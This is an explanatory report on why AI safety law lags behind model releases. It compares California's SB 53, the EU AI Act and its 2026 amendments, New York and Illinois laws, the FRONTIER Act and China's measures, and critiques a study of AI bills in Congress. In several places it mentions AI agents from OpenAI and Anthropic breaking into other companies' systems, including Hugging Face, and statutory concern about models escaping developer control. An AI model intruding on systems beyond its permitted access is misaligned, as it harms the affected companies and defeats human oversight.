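# Why AI safety policy has lagged behind deployment, and what a policy grounding for AI safety would need to contain

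## What AI safety policy is and how a rule becomes binding

AI safety policy is public policy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It consists of the laws, regulations, technical standards and public promises that affect how companies build, test and release their most capable systems. Governments took up the subject in earnest in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. That year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the European Union was reworking its draft AI Act to deal with generative models, and governments met for the first AI Safety Summit. Companies have since released new models every few months, while laws about those models have taken years to write and some do not yet apply. Policy lag is the time between a system's release, or the first sign of a hazard, and an enforceable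 rule about it.

Safety laws make up a small part of what newspapers call AI legislation. Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in the US states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects including deepfakes, biased hiring software and rogue AI systems. Frontier safety laws have a narrower target, which California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) calls catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's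 escape from the control of its developer or user.

A policy grounding for AI safety is the set of binding rules, technical standards and public institutions that would form the basis for decisions to build and release AI systems. In most places, developers still make those decisions largely on their own judgement. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. California's legislature acknowledged this practice in the opening findings of SB 53, but also found that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

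### Models, developers and deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Legislators single out this small group of developers because their models could pose unusually serious risks, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains. Legislators have trouble defining the group without also including developers of fairly harmless models.

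Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

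Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by the public, by customers or inside the company. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, often before or without releasing it. Statutes can define deployment more narrowly. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, unless the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

Under this narrow definition, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but not when only its own engineers use the model. For internal use, SB 53 requires large developers to cover it in their safety frameworks and to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk arising from it, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from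 the state's public records act.

### Kinds of instrument and who can enforce them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, and no regulator can fine a company merely for breaking it. The company's reasons to keep it are its reputation and the prospect that legislators will act if it doesn't. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to write and publish safety frameworks; CSIS counts 20 signatories. On 29 September 2026, top AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Donald Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month.

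An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government. It binds federal agencies, but it can bind companies only if it draws on a power that Congress has already granted. A later president can cancel it, as Trump did in January 2025 when he revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. His administration's June 2026 order set up only a voluntary framework, in which participating companies give the government access to their models before release. Yet on 12 June, according to CSIS, the government also issued an export-control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two models from the developer Anthropic. Export-control law already gave the executive branch the power to issue that directive, so the government could compel a frontier developer even though its AI safety framework was voluntary.

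An executive order can also target laws made by others, as when a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of those laws, since only a court or Congress can set a state law aside.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, normally with the signature of a governor or president. It binds companies directly, but its effect depends on the enforcement power it grants. SB 53 gives that power only to the state Attorney General, who must bring a civil action and can seek at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the clause provides no penalty if they fail to do so.

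Statutes also have a rank order. A federal statute can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. Federal law can preempt SB 53, which in turn preempts any rule a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Legislatures often leave the details to an agency, which sets them by regulation. A regulation is as binding as a statute if the agency stays within the power the legislature gave it. The usual American procedure is notice and comment: the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and then issues a final text. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies heavily on this procedure. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set 180-day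 deadlines for three sets of rules, including one on the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The federal Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opted in, could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. Until the Under Secretary finished the rules, developers would know that they needed a framework but not what minimum requirements it had to meet.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for how to do something, such as test a model or protect its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs). Expert bodies write standards, and nobody has to follow one until a statute, a regulation or a contract makes it compulsory. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards into its framework, but does not require it to follow any particular one. The EU's Code of Practice for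 General-Purpose AI Models is an intermediate form, which companies may sign as a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

These categories overlap in practice. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework, but the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty if the developer fails to comply with the framework it published.

### How one rule became binding

This duty to publish a framework and follow it began with promises that companies made at Seoul in May 2024. California was already considering a more demanding bill by then. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed obligations on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and it included a provision for shutting models down. Industry objected strongly, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

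Newsom then commissioned a study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published in June 2025, reviewed the research and drew out principles that lawmakers could use, but took no position on any particular legislation. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. CSIS notes that legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July, then removed it before the final text. The bill was enacted, meaning it became law, when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

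The date of application, from which companies have to comply, came later, and for SB 53 it was 1 January 2026 (UC Davis, *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*). Companies then had duties whose practical meaning was still partly open, and guidance has to settle it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, still treated some basic matters as California's to decide: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. The statute sets a timetable for some of this. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and from that date the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly on the incidents it has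 reviewed.

The last stage is first enforcement, when the Attorney General takes a developer to court. This matters beyond any fine because no one can be sure how much the law requires until a court applies its wording to an actual company. SB 53, for example, forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

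California's law took effect soon after it was signed, but elsewhere a law can be enacted years before anyone can be penalized for breaking it. In May 2024, Colorado enacted an AI Act that requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026, the state had delayed the act's provisions until at least June 2026, more than two years after enactment.

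The EU's AI Act dates from June 2024. Under its Article 113, as adopted, providers of general-purpose models had duties from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for those providers applied only from 2 August 2026. For the year in between, a provider could breach the Act without risking a fine under that article. Whether a law constrains a company today therefore depends on when someone can start imposing penalties, and the date of signature is a poor guide to that.

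### The instruments that recur

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's SB 53 in requiring developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the New York legislature passed its own version in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. An opinion article on Fox News gives 2027 as the year it takes effect.

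Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits. According to Dunne (2026), no other American jurisdiction requires them. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares all three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It defends mandated transparency as the right place to start, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The federal instruments are less settled. The June 2026 order makes its framework for pre-release access voluntary, and CSIS notes that the administration had hesitated over whether to make it mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would preempt the core of all three state laws. It went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July 2026, and the legislative tracker LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*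 (2026) reports that on 16 September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to take up AI legislation at once, citing the cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

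| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Date | Status in December 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | Adopted June 2024 | In force, applying in stages; fines for providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 under the text as adopted | Regulates AI by level of risk, with added duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Makes frontier developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents |
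| RAISE Act | New York | Signed 19 December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect in 2027 | Sets similar duties of disclosure and incident reporting, with a state oversight office |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted | Adds independent audits of developers' safety practices |
| Executive order on pre-release access | United States, federal executive | June 2026 | Issued; voluntary for companies | Lets the government examine advanced models before release |
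| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill in House committees; not law | Would set federal safety rules for frontier developers and preempt state laws on the same matters |

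## Measuring how far policy lags behind deployment

Measuring policy lag requires a start date and an end date. People who complain that law is slow, a complaint known as the "pacing problem", often give neither. The size of the lag depends heavily on which dates one picks, so critics can disagree about whether the same law was prompt or years late. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), called the pacing problem probably the greatest challenge for effective AI governance.

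### Choosing the two dates

Policy lag can be measured from the day a company releases a system or from the day someone first documents the hazard. For ChatGPT, these are the same day. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025) and warned in its launch post that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions or show bias (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model came from a series that finished training in early 2022, and measuring from then would add roughly eight to ten months to every figure below.

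The lag can be measured to the date a law is enacted, the date it starts to apply, or the date an authority gains the power to penalize violations. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, Liu (2026) counts a government response as ending the lag only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens an official inquiry by a regulator or competition authority, or gets money or practical help to the people affected. Speeches and early rounds of consultation do not count. By that test, the promises companies made at Seoul in May 2024 did not end the lag.

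Policy lag ends when a rule becomes enforceable, so strictly speaking, it should be measured up to the date when violations can first be penalized. The date the rule starts to apply is still worth recording, because some companies start to comply before anyone can fine them.

### Counting from ChatGPT

The table shows the number of months from 30 November 2022 to each possible end date. The last column gives a minimum count of the flagship models OpenAI alone had released by that date, excluding smaller and specialized versions.

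| End event | Date | Months after ChatGPT | OpenAI flagship releases since ChatGPT (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act signed | 13 June 2024 | 18 | 3 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 | 6 |
| SB 53 signed in California | 29 September 2025 | 34 | 7 |
| SB 53 applies, with penalties | 1 January 2026 | 37 | 9 |
| EU can fine providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 | 11 |
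| EU deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 56 | not yet known |

The first six releases are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed between August and December 2025, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out in the first half of 2026. Including Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers would make the count several times larger.

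Whether the EU or California was faster depends on which event marks the end of the lag. The EU signed its law about 15 months before California did, and its duties took effect five months sooner. But California could penalize a developer seven months before the EU could. Because the choice of end event can make either legislature look fast or slow, a claim about lag should always state the end event it uses.

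The figures also describe only one product. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties began, so its lag to an applicable duty was zero and its lag to a possible fine was just under a year. When a law covers a class of models, the long delay happens only once. The law then covers each new model in the class from release, provided the model still fits the definition.

General-purpose AI models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, though software developers could still use it. Most of the public had therefore stopped using GPT-4 before the EU's duties applied to any model.

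### How the EU's AI Act came to apply

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT was released. EU leaders asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI in October 2020, and it proposed the law on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a commentary that summarizes reporting by The New York Times, that the Commission had uses such as facial recognition in mind. The proposal classified systems by what people used them for, which suited a hiring tool better than a model with many uses.

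Lawmakers noticed that gap before the public did. The Future of Life Institute's *Historic Timeline* records that on 13 May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council (where member states' governments negotiate laws), published a text that would regulate general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was released six and a half months later. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks.

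The formal steps took another half-year. Parliament approved the text in plenary on 13 March 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024), and the Council approved it on 21 May. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 13 June, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

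Of the 44 months from ChatGPT's release to the first possible fine, legislators took 12 to reach a political deal and six to turn it into a signed law. The remaining 26 or so were waiting periods they had written into the Act. Well over half of the lag therefore came from dates the legislators chose, which drafters control far more directly than the pace of negotiation.

Companies did use the last of those waiting periods. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the EU's code of practice and were implementing it before fines were possible. Its AI Office had received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" since August 2025. This supports treating August 2025 as a date when the policy had practical effect, though the evidence is the regulator's account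 of its own work. The Office also said it would keep using these dialogues first and turn to formal powers only where the dialogues were not enough.

Some public bodies missed their own deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, had to be in place by 2 August 2025. Parekh reports that its 60 members were not appointed until June 2026.

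Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other companies' systems. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal cases could open that month. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the EU had not yet fined a provider under these rules.

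#### The 2026 amendments

While the general-purpose rules were coming into effect, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The European Parliament and Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the result became law as their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

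The postponed rules cover high-risk systems:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Legislators' stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. They did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* confirms. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

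The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will start to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the 2021 proposal. The delay will also have effects after that date, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch stand-alone systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

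The amendments took under eight months from proposal to signature, compared with almost 38 for the original Act. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied. The comparison is not quite fair, because amending a law is easier than writing one, but it suggests that the EU can legislate within a year when a deadline is close and the institutions broadly agree.

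### China's interim measures

China's binding rules on generative AI took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of the EU's 32-month lag. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for about a month. It issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other agencies that July, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

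Even that figure may be too high. OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so one could instead measure the lag from the launch of Ernie Bot, a rival from the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the measures took effect, so there was no lag if one counts from the public opening.

The agencies could move fast because existing cybersecurity and data laws already let them write rules without a new statute. They also reused parts of the system they had recently built to regulate recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Under the measures, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilize people has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the state. Because the agencies acted quickly, they were able to examine the main chatbots before the public had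 them.

It made the rules somewhat less precise. The April draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. The final text requires them only to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The agencies also exempted organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures don't cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory. As the word "interim" suggests, the agencies expected to revise the measures.

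The larger problem with the comparison is that the rules serve a different purpose. Many of the duties concern content, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values", and the measures contain nothing like SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A government that already licenses and censors online services can extend that control to chatbots in a few months. Much of the speed came from delegating power to an agency, which another legislature could do without copying the censorship. It would still have to write the safety duties that the Chinese measures lack.

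### What a count of months leaves out

Existing laws applied to AI companies before AI statutes did. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about a month. The authority relied on the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. By July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law. People who are harmed can also sue under ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. The EU's 2026 amendments state that their new bans on sexual material do not prevent criminal prosecution or affect individuals' remedies under national law.

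The lag is close to zero for these general laws, which is the best argument against the claim that AI developers operate in a legal vacuum. But these laws are a poor substitute for a frontier safety law. A damages claim normally needs a victim, a provable cause and a defendant able to pay, and the defendant might be unable to pay after an event that kills dozens of people. General law also seldom requires a developer to test for a particular danger before release. The Commission proposed liability rules in September 2022 to make claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

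Measuring the lag from release also misses whatever happens before release. OpenAI had the model series behind ChatGPT for months before the public did, and developers now run their newest models as agents inside their own companies. Parekh writes that the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release in Europe, which left the break-in at Hugging Face in a gray area. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were still disputing the Act's reach in October. A hazard that arises before release has no release date to measure from. Measuring from the incident instead makes the lag appear to be zero, because duties on general-purpose models had already applied for about a year, but nobody could say with confidence that those duties covered the conduct. SB 53, by contrast, does extend to internal use.

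Finally, a law can take effect on time but require little. Similarly, Liu argues that under reporting rules, regulators may respond quickly to the deployments they can see and still lag badly if they see only a small share of them. Penalties can also be too small to matter. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer it can penalize, one with just over $500 million. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be about $15 million for the same company, and it rises with turnover while California's stays fixed. California gained the power to penalize developers seven months before the EU did, but for the largest developers, only the EU's penalties could affect a decision to release a model.

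## Why rules come late: knowledge and procedure

Some of the delay in AI safety law would remain even if every legislator and developer wanted binding rules. Legislators have to learn what a rule should prevent and what a company could do to comply. They then have to get a bill through a procedure that stops most bills on any subject.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law. Larry Downes's *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) describes it as technology changing exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. A faster legislature would solve the problem if speed were the only difficulty.

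David Collingridge had already described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Legislating sooner does not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators then have less information.

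AI fits this account in some ways. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, and negotiators then had to add rules for models with no fixed use. AI also becomes entrenched. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that computing centres and model platforms become hard to reverse once investments, technical standards and working routines have settled around them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

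Individual models are much less entrenched, since developers replace their flagship models several times a year. A legislature that acts too late for one model can still apply a duty to the next.

The dilemma applies least well to foresight, because researchers described many of AI's hazards in advance. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the reports of 18 state AI committees with the research in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published work on AI risks. The possibility of an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research papers and in none of the state reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the papers and 16% of the reports. Some gap is expected, since the repository collects papers that list risks, while state committees also had to consider schools, jobs and their own agencies. But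 the committees entirely left out a hazard that researchers had already described.

California's legislators did act on such warnings, covering autonomous cyberattacks in SB 53 the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They had foreseen this kind of event, but not which model would carry it out, how likely it was or which precaution would have stopped it.

A drafter can name a hazard with general knowledge but needs detailed knowledge to write a specific duty, and often there is no way to get it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and found significant gaps between what governments wanted to require and the technical tools available to do it. For AI, then, the missing knowledge is mostly about measurement. Whether legislators should act before they have it is a separate question.

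### A study of AI bills in Congress

*From Proposals to Enactment* (Khan, Rushdi and Akengin), presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses the legislative record to examine why the United States has no AI safety law. It concludes that Congress has plenty of bills but rarely acts on them.

They collected 150 AI-related bills from Congress.gov, the official database, covering 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by subject and by how far each had got. They reported that Congress either passed or declined 4.23% of AI bills, compared with 6.25% of all bills, and called this share the "action rate". Three of the 150 passed, none of them on AI safety.

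| Outcome | Bills | Share of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled in a House or Senate committee | 89 | 59.3% |
| No action after introduction | 26 | 17.3% |
| Expired without action | 14 | 9.3% |
| Placed on a calendar but not taken up | 13 | 8.7% |
| Passed | 3 | 2.0% |
| Declined | 1 | 0.7% |

These counts do not match the headline figure of 4.23%. Three bills passed and one declined make 2.7% of 150, whereas 4.23% would be about six bills. The categories also add up to only 146, which leaves four bills unexplained. On either figure, Congress rarely passes or declines an AI bill, but it would be wrong to quote 4.23% as the share that became law, because the figure is defined to include bills that Congress turned down.

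Khan and his co-authors next used a logistic regression to find which bills stall. This method estimates how each feature of a bill changes the odds of an outcome while the other features stay the same. Their model had 12 features: eight subject categories, the chamber where the bill started, the sponsor's party, whether the bill had sponsors from both parties, and the number of sponsors. They used a penalized version, which shrinks the estimates toward zero to reduce the risk of reading too much into a small sample. They fitted it on 80% of the bills, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this on 100 random resamples.

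Only the number of sponsors was statistically significant (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027). Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Khan et al. suggest that a broader coalition brings more debate, which makes a bill less likely to move through committee.

*Position*, a 2026 ICML paper on bridging the gap between AI development and regulation, repeats the 4.23% figure. It names three "primary correlates" of stalling: committee "pigeonholing" (leaving a bill in committee without a vote), difficulty coordinating many sponsors, and gaps in expertise. It proposes planned adaptation, independent oversight and "preemptive enactment", which Khan and colleagues describe as rules that take effect automatically when a risk crosses a set threshold.

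### Testing the finding

The result on sponsors is weak. If the 12 features were independent of one another and none of them mattered, at least one would still show a p-value of 0.027 or lower about 28% of the time. Researchers guard against this with a Bonferroni correction, which here would lower the cutoff for significance from 0.05 to about 0.004. Khan and colleagues say they applied the correction, but their p-values look uncorrected. Correcting the p-values would have multiplied each by 12, up to a maximum of 1, so most of the other features would show a value of 1, but none of them does.

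The direction of cause is also uncertain. Members can sponsor a bill for as long as it is pending, so a bill that sits in committee for two years has more time to gather sponsors than one that moves quickly. Members may also sponsor a bill they expect to fail, to show voters where they stand. *From Proposals to Enactment* ends by calling for "coalition-backed" safety policies, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that more sponsors slow a bill down.

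The other two correlates explain even less. Finding that bills stall because committees don't vote on them nearly restates the outcome. None of the 12 features measures expertise, so the regression cannot show whether a lack of it caused any delay.

#### Do AI bills fare worse than other bills?

They probably do not. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 67,296 measures introduced and 1,322 completed (2.0%) for the four Congresses from 2017 to 2024. Three AI bills out of 150 is also 2.0%. LegiScan's total includes resolutions that could never become law, so the rate for bills alone must be somewhat higher. Even using Khan and his co-authors' numbers, the difference between 4.23% and 6.25% is three bills in a sample of 150.

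Their sample also includes bills that were still pending, since August 2025 was about eight months into a Congress that lasts until January 2027. Using only finished Congresses is fairer, and *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) gives AI figures for two of them. The table compares these with LegiScan's totals.

| Congress | All measures completed | AI bills enacted |
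|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–22) | 365 of 17,823 (2.0%) | 6 of 75 (8.0%) |
| 118th (2023–24) | 275 of 19,315 (1.4%) | 0 of 150 (0%) |
| Both | 640 of 37,138 (1.7%) | 6 of 225 (2.7%) |

The success rate for AI bills swings from 8% to zero because the numbers are so small, and the 75 bills counted for the 117th Congress include broader bills with provisions on AI. Over both Congresses, AI bills did at least as well as other bills. Most bills fail whatever their subject, so the failure of AI bills needs no explanation specific to AI.

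Counting bills one by one also misses text that becomes law inside another bill. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls such proposals "hitchhikers". *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues) found that more bills now become law this way than on their own. The 118th Congress passed no standalone AI bill, but Carvão and colleagues note that its defence authorization act for 2025 contained AI provisions, mainly on training, pilot programmes and a security centre for the Department of Defense.

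Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 AI-related federal laws between 2016 and 2025, against Khan and his co-authors' three. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) found 240 federal AI bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 alone, so the figure of 150 since 2017 must be a selection. Despite these higher counts, Congress has still not passed a statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

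A low success rate is also a poor measure of lag. Congress needs only one frontier law, and the number of failed bills is a weak predictor of when that law will pass. If ten members introduce ten versions of the same idea and one passes within a month, the other nine still count as failures.

#### What the states add

State legislatures provide a larger sample. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analysed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across parties decided which bills became law after reaching one. The paper puts the states' enactment rate at eight times the federal rate, roughly in line with *2025 State of State AI Policy*, which counts 144 laws from 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, or 12%. State legislatures generally pass a larger share of their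 bills than Congress does, so this advantage is not specific to AI either.

The result on committees weakens the case for the federal study's proposal to remedy pigeonholing with dedicated AI committees. If state bills get stuck in specialist committees, adding another might only create one more place for them to stall. The evidence cannot settle this, because legislative leaders may send the most difficult bills to specialist committees, and those bills would be hard to pass through any committee.

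### The two-year clock

The congressional calendar is a simpler cause of delay, because bills that haven't passed expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea typically takes two to five years to mature in Congress, as each interested group gets its say. At that pace, sponsors will usually have to introduce a bill more than once.

Much of the 118th Congress's work on AI consisted of gathering information. A Senate working group held nine forums with more than 150 experts in the autumn of 2023, then published a roadmap in May 2024 that contained no draft legislation. The House created a task force in February 2024, which published a 273-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations that December, a few weeks before the Congress ended. One person in the Senate complained to Carvão and colleagues of "a lot of fact gathering" that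 other institutions had already done.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House task force, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, 19 months after the task force's report and less than six months before the bill would expire. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, but it followed a vetoed bill and an expert study. A drafter who wants quick passage should therefore expect to do most of the work before introducing the bill.

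### The expertise gap

Developers know more about their models than legislative staff do. A legislature could close part of this gap by hiring people with technical skills. Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, but abolished it in the 1990s. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply the expertise instead. According to the R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress*, congressional committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, and support agencies such as the Congressional Research Service have 39% fewer.

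Congressional staff were dissatisfied with their access to expertise well before ChatGPT. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staff called access to nonpartisan expertise "very important" but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff to use AI, told a House committee in March 2026 that staff at every session said they felt behind. The House's AI centre had no dedicated staff or budget. This testimony is about using AI tools at work, so it is only indirect evidence about the ability to draft AI law.

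The rest of the knowledge gap consists of private facts, which hiring cannot supply. Suppose staff want to require a safety test for models above a certain capability level. They need to know how current models perform on the test, how long it takes and what problems developers have already seen. Developers hold most of that information, and staff cannot easily check their answers, so they consult rival companies, academics and campaign groups, who may disagree. By the time staff have drafted the rule, a newer model may have made some of the answers out of date.

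In *AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and Gailmard argue that this reliance on a few self-interested companies creates "a dangerous dynamic" between industry experts and legislators. They advise governments to improve their own understanding before they regulate, and warn against rushing into rules that are badly calibrated or impossible to follow. Following that advice alone would lengthen the lag. A legislature can shorten the lag by first requiring disclosure, as California did, so that the state collects information while legislators consider a more demanding law.

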